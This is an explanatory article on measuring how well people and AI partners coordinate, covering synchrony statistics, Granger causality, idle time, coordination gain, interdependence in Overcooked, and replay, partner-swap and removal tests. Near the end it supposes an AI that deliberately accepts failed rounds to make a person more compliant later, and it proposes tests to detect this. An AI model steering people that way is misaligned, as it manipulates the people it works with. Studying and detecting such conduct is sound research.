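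Finally, researchers can take the AI away, or replace it with a different partner, and see whether the person returns to her earlier habits. Al Afif did not test this, but planned a second session to find out what people retain. A lasting change can be good, since a patient who practises with a virtual partner wants to keep the improvement. It is more worrying if a cook still avoids onions in a kitchen where nothing blocks them.

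## How should fluent coordination be evaluated?

A designer needs to know whether a person and an AI coordinate well before asking whether the AI leads the person towards the right goal. The two most obvious measures of coordination, close synchrony and a high team score, can both be misleading.

Close synchrony may come from one partner doing all the adapting. In the simple tapping model, a pair removes 90 percent of an error at the next tap whether the person corrects 50 percent and the machine 40 percent, or the person corrects 90 percent and the machine is an ordinary metronome.

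A high team score may come from two agents working independently. If each Overcooked cook fills their own pot and serves their own soup, the team can score well without either cook helping the other, and might score just as well if the cooks worked in separate kitchens.

Fluency is how well the partners' actions fit together in time, both as measured and as the partners experience it. Each measure below captures part of it.

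### Size and variability of asynchrony

Suppose three accompanists each play four notes with a singer. A positive number means that the accompanist was late:

| Asynchronies | Average | Average size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms | 0 ms |
| 30, −30, 30, −30 ms | 0 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| 10, −10, 10, −10 ms | 0 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |

Researchers need to report both the size and the variability of asynchronies. An accompanist whose early and late notes cancel out can have an average asynchrony of zero, and one who is late by the same amount on every note has a standard deviation of zero. Neither measure shows who is adapting, or whether the pair has drifted from their intended tempo.

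### Who follows whom

Lagged cross-correlations give some idea of who is adapting to whom. Konvalinka and colleagues used them to find that people tapping together were following each other. But one person's timing can resemble the other's earlier timing simply because both keep repeating the same pattern.

Granger causality is a stricter measure. It asks whether one partner's past helps to predict what the other does now, beyond what the other's own past already predicts. Let x be the loudness of one violinist and y the loudness of her partner. Researchers fit two models:

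own past only: xₜ = a₁xₜ₋₁ + … + aₚxₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

both pasts: xₜ = c₁xₜ₋₁ + … + cₚxₜ₋ₚ + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

Here p is how many past measurements the models use, and e and u are their errors. The strength of the influence from y to x is:

G = ln(variance of e / variance of u)

If adding the partner's past reduces the variance of the errors from 4 to 3, G is about 0.29. If it doesn't reduce the variance, G is 0.

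*Follow the sound of my violin* (Klein, Wood and colleagues, 2022) used this measure with professional violinists who played along with recordings of two folk tunes. For each tune, eight violinists played along eight times in a row. The recorded violinist varied her timing and loudness freely, so the others could not match her just by playing the right notes. As expected, the measured influence was stronger from the recording to the live violinist than the other way round.

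Over the eight attempts, this influence fell while the violinists became better synchronised with the recording. Klein and colleagues suggest that the violinists came to rely more on their memory of the performance and less on what they had just heard. The influence may also have fallen simply because, as two performances become more alike, the past of one adds less to what the past of the other already shows. G is 0 if they are identical. Either way, measured influence can fall as coordination improves, so designers should not treat G as a score to maximise.

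The violinists' synchrony improved even though their partner was a recording, which cannot adapt. This is direct evidence that better synchrony doesn't require a more responsive partner.

Granger causality can also get the direction wrong. If a violinist remembers that the recording is about to get louder and starts her crescendo half a second early, her past playing helps predict the recording, so she appears to influence it. A hidden cause can produce the same error. When two players follow a conductor and one responds faster, the faster player may seem to lead the slower one.

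Researchers can test the measure in a setting where they already know who is leading. Klein and colleagues describe a study of a string quartet in which Chang and colleagues secretly assigned one player as leader. The leader's body sway predicted the followers' sway more than the reverse, even when the players could not see each other. When the researchers chose a different leader, the pattern of influence changed too. Evaluators of an AI partner could run a similar check by telling the person to lead in some rounds and follow in others.

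### Idle time and functional delay

Many shared tasks have no beat, so roboticists have developed measures based on when each partner is working. *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) collects and compares them. Human idle time and robot idle time are the shares of the task that each partner spends doing nothing. Concurrent activity is the share during which both are working. Functional delay is the time between one partner finishing a job and the other starting the job that depends on it.

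Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019), in *MAD-TN*, proposed adding concurrent inactivity, the time in which neither partner acts. Anyone who knows the other times can calculate it:

neither acts = total time − person acts − AI acts + both act

Suppose a task takes 100 seconds. The person acts for 70 seconds and the AI for 60, including 40 seconds when both act at once. The person is therefore idle for 30 percent of the task and the AI for 40 percent, and neither acts for 100 − 70 − 60 + 40 = 10 seconds. A second team finishes in the same time but divides the work differently:

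| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 70 s | 90 s |
| AI acts | 60 s | 40 s |
| Both act | 40 s | 30 s |
| Neither acts | 10 s | 0 s |
| Person idle | 30% | 10% |
| AI idle | 40% | 60% |

The person in the second team works 20 seconds longer to get the same result. She may have taken over some of the AI's jobs, or spent the extra time walking around it. Yet her team may look more efficient, because somebody is always working and she waits less. These measures count any movement as activity, even when it is unnecessary, as when the agents in the household tasks moved objects they didn't need to.

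Two teams can also have the same totals and still feel very different. A person who is idle for 30 seconds might get one long rest while the AI finishes the job, or she might have to stop 15 times, for two seconds each, because the AI is in her way.

Functional delay helps distinguish these cases because it is measured at each handover. If the person finishes chopping an onion at 20 seconds and the AI starts cooking it at 23, the delay is 3 seconds. A negative delay means the AI began its part before the person finished theirs. As with asynchrony, an average can hide problems, since one job that starts 3 seconds late and another that starts 3 seconds early give an average delay of 0.

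Isaacson and colleagues also propose a measure called resource delay, which shows who is waiting for whom. Suppose the person puts down a plate at 20 seconds. If the AI was ready for it at 17 seconds, the AI waited, and the resource delay is 3 seconds. If the AI was not ready until 25 seconds, the plate sat unused, and the resource delay is −5 seconds. In the first case the AI might have done something else before coming for the plate, while in the second it should have come sooner.

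Researchers need to explain exactly what they count as idle. *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that, in a real assembly task, the person was idle 24.3 percent of the time, the robot 30.8 percent, and both at once 3.9 percent. By the formula above, both should have been active about 49 percent of the time, but the reported figure is 30.7 percent. The paper must use at least one of the terms differently. It also counts the robot as idle while the robot watches the person, which an observer might reasonably consider part of its job.

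### What people's ratings add

Hoffman also asked people to watch simulated collaborations and rate how fluent they seemed. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ratings were related to functional delay and human idle time, but not significantly to robot idle time or concurrent activity. Surprisingly, viewers rated the team as more fluent when the human was idle for longer. Hoffman tentatively suggested that viewers saw the chance to rest as a benefit.

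Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a person working with a real robot. About 50 people watched each set of three videos and rated their agreement with eight statements, such as "The human-robot team worked fluently together." Most ratings hardly differed between videos, including nearly all of those for human idle time. Shorter functional delays may have made the robot seem slightly more cooperative, but the evidence was very weak.

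The clearest result came from a set of videos in which the share of time both partners were active rose from 28 to 49 percent. People thought the team in the video with the most simultaneous activity was more fluent than the team in the video with the least. Weiss and colleagues present this mainly as evidence that people dislike seeing both partners idle. But the share of time both were idle fell only from 5.1 to 3.3 percent, so the much larger increase in simultaneous activity may explain the result better. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations with these videos.

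All of these ratings came from people watching videos, who didn't have to wait for the robot or work harder because it was slow. The ratings may therefore not reflect how the collaboration would feel to the person working with the robot.

Participants' own ratings can also mislead, because people may rate a collaboration highly even when the partners adapt to each other less. In *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (2025), Van Zoelen gave some people a tool for recording ways of working that had emerged with a machine partner, so that the machine could use them again. They rated the collaboration much more highly than people without the tool did. Their teams also improved more over time, although this advantage disappeared in more complex situations. However, the tool encouraged people to direct the machine, and the partners did not adapt to each other as those without the tool did.

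People may have preferred being in charge, which is a good reason to give them the tool. But a researcher with only the ratings might have concluded that the partners had become better at adapting to each other. It would help to ask separately whether the collaboration was pleasant, whether the AI responded to the person, and how much work the person had to do.

### Coordination gain

Two skilled people may do well together simply because both are skilled. Coordination gain is how much better a pair does than their individual skills predict. Putra and Kano used this idea to pick out the good pairs in their ball game:

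coordination gain = joint score − (α + β × average solo score)

Here α and β come from fitting a line to the scores of all the pairs. This allows for the joint task being harder than the solo one, but it means the gain compares pairs with each other and doesn't show whether people benefit from having a partner. For example, two people who averaged 91 percent alone could expect to score about 85 percent together. If they scored 87, their gain would be about 2 points, even though they did worse together than alone.

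With an AI, the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose that in ten minutes a person can serve 6 soups alone, an AI can serve 9 alone, and together they serve 12:

| Baseline | Expected soups | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the two solo scores | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| The better partner working alone | 9 | 3 |
| Both working in separate kitchens | 15 | −3 |

The second baseline shows whether the person and the AI should work together at all if there is only one kitchen. Moghaddam and Alipour argue for this comparison, citing an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams of people and AI essentially never reached their full potential for making up for each other's mistakes. In their example of factory robots working alongside people, they would compare the team with both people working without robots and a fully automated factory floor.

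The third baseline shows whether two cooks serve less soup in total when they share a kitchen. These two would serve more in separate kitchens, so they are probably getting in each other's way.

### Interdependence

Coordination gain still doesn't show whether partners are helping each other. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in Overcooked by tracking interdependence between the cooks. Two cooks are interdependent when one's action makes possible something the other then does, such as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up and cooks it. The interdependence is constructive if it helps them reach their shared goal. Passing the same onion back and forth would not be constructive, because it wouldn't help them serve soup.

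Biswas and colleagues found that agents could earn high scores with little constructive interdependence. The correlation between score and interdependence was 0.81 in kitchens where the cooks had to cooperate and 0.19 where cooperation was optional, so interdependence accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores in the first case and 4 percent in the second. A team score is therefore a reasonable sign of cooperation only when the task requires it.

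The researchers also counted how often agents ignored people's attempts to cooperate, a failure that a score can easily hide. If a person leaves an onion on the counter and the AI walks past it to fetch another, the soup still gets made, but the person learns that helping is pointless.

More interdependence isn't always better. Passing every onion across the counter would be pointless if the other cook could reach the onions just as quickly. It is best to look at interdependence alongside the score. If the cooks in the example started passing each other ingredients and served 16 soups instead of 12, they would be doing better than two cooks in separate kitchens. If they served 10, their score would have fallen even though they were cooperating more.

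### Disturbing one partner's timing

All the measures so far describe what happened, but different kinds of partner could produce the same record. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something and see how each partner responds.

The simplest change is to disturb one partner's timing. In another quartet study that Klein and colleagues describe, Badino and colleagues introduced changes that only the leader knew about. The players' head movements then predicted one another's more strongly, as we would expect if the others had to rely on the leader for information.

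This kind of test can separate prediction from reaction. Suppose a person usually hands the AI a plate every 20 seconds, and the AI usually starts to reach for it a second before she is ready. Its negative functional delay suggests that it is predicting her. But it might just be following a clock. To find out, the researchers could secretly ask her to vary how long she takes, and sometimes to stop just before the handover:

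| How the AI chooses when to reach | She takes longer than usual but moves normally | She stops just before the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a clock | Reaches at the usual time, too early | Reaches at the usual time |
| Reacts to the handover | Reaches after she offers the plate | Doesn't reach |
| Predicts from her movements | Reaches just before she is ready | Starts to reach, then has to stop |

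The mistake in the last cell is useful evidence because an AI that reacts only to the offered plate would not make it. But an AI that follows a clock would also reach too soon when she stops, so the test needs both kinds of change.

A disturbance can also distinguish adaptation from mirroring if copying the person would damage the shared task. For example, she might rush after both partners have agreed to hold the tempo. If synchrony were the only measure, a partner that rushed with her would get the better score.

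### Replacing a partner with a recording

A replay test shows whether a partner's responses help coordination. In a tapping task, researchers can record the AI's taps during a session with one person and play them back to her later. If she does as well with the recording as with the live AI, its responses to her were not helping much.

Recordings are less suitable for a kitchen because a recorded cook might try to pick up an onion that is no longer there, and the team would then fail for reasons unrelated to responsiveness. Researchers could instead let the AI choose its actions as usual but show it what a different person did in an earlier game. Collisions would still cause part of any drop in performance, but an AI that did just as well without seeing its actual partner could not have been adapting to that partner. This is worth checking because Biswas and colleagues warn in their NestRL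 paper that an agent may work reasonably well with many partners while ignoring them completely.

Half of the participants should play with the recording before they play with the live AI. Klein's violinists improved over eight attempts with the same recording, so people who played with the live AI first might do well with its recording because they had learned what was coming.

A replay test, which replaces the AI with a recording, can't distinguish adaptation from mirroring. An AI that copies a person's every mistake is responding to her, but the recording might produce a better result.

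### Swapping partners

When a pair does well, the reason may be the person, the AI, or something the two have learned about each other. Researchers can separate these by swapping partners. Suppose two people each spend a week working with their own copy of an AI, and then exchange copies for a day:

| | First person's AI | Second person's AI |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 12 soups | 9 soups |
| Second person | 9 soups | 10 soups |

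The original teams serve 22 soups in total and the swapped teams serve 18, an advantage of 2 soups per team. Individual skill can't explain the difference, because each person and each AI contributes once to both totals. The partners must have developed something specific to their own team.

The swap doesn't show whether the AI learned the person's habits or the person learned to work around the AI's. To find out, researchers could return each person to their original copy of the AI after secretly erasing what that copy had learned about them. If performance barely fell, the person had probably done most of the adapting.

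Putra and Kano's study included a simple kind of partner swap, because in three-person sessions everyone played with both of the others. But three joint scores are not enough to identify a good pairing, because some set of individual contributions will always explain them perfectly. If the pairs score 90, 80 and 70, for example, the three people could have contributed 50, 40 and 30. Putra and Kano could study coordination gain only because they had also measured how each person played alone.

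A swap midway through a session can show how quickly partners adjust, as in the tests of TALENTS and CooT. Researchers should look at each round separately instead of comparing averages before and after. Van Zoelen found that people and machines usually kept to one way of working for a while, then suddenly changed to another. If one pair adjusts after two rounds and another after eight, averaging their results would suggest a gradual improvement that neither pair experienced.

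### Taking the AI away

The last test is to remove the AI and see what the person can still do. Suppose she serves 6 soups alone before working with the AI, 12 with it, and 5 alone afterwards. That is only 1 fewer than she started with, but if people who practised alone for the same time now serve 8, it is 3 fewer than she might have served had she done the same.

Whether this matters depends on why she is using the AI. A cook who wants to serve dinner may be happy to leave the chopping to it permanently, but an apprentice who wants to learn has reason to object. The loss matters to both if the AI sometimes fails. Moghaddam and Alipour give the example of workers who learn where a robot usually gives way and come to depend on it. They may coordinate smoothly with the robot for months until it behaves unexpectedly.

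Removing the AI can show that it has changed a person's habits, but not whether it was leading or steering. To distinguish the two, researchers need to alter what the AI could gain from changing the person. They could tell it that the current round is the last, or set its planning horizon to a single round. An AI that leads because its plan works better now would still propose that plan, while one that had been accepting failed rounds to make the person more compliant later would no longer have a reason to do so.

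This test assumes that the AI plans ahead and uses the information about the horizon. But an AI might have learned by trial and error that insisting earns more reward, and keep insisting out of habit. To test such an AI, the researchers would have to retrain a copy with rewards that ended after each round and compare it with the original.

### What researchers measure now

Few studies are long or interactive enough for these tests. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed in 2026, neither side adapted in 23, only the people adapted in 12, only the AI adapted in 8, and both adapted in 7.

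We can't use these figures to estimate what share of all research ignores adaptation, because the reviewers chose works to cover as many methods as possible and included some datasets and theoretical papers. Still, nearly half of what they found involved no adaptation, which is striking because they were looking specifically for research relevant to adaptive collaboration.

They propose a benchmark that follows the same partners over repeated sessions and compares their performance in each session with what the better partner could do alone. It should also track whether people rely on the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, since a single measurement at the end could miss people gradually coming to trust it blindly. In the factory example, they would also record how waiting time is divided between people and robots and whether a new worker gets faster.

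Such studies would be expensive, but a researcher who already has an AI and participants can run some of the tests above in a single afternoon by recording solo scores, logging when each partner is active, and including a few unexpected pauses. Swapping partners takes little longer. Only the removal test needs weeks, because a person is unlikely to lose a skill or become dependent on an AI in an hour.
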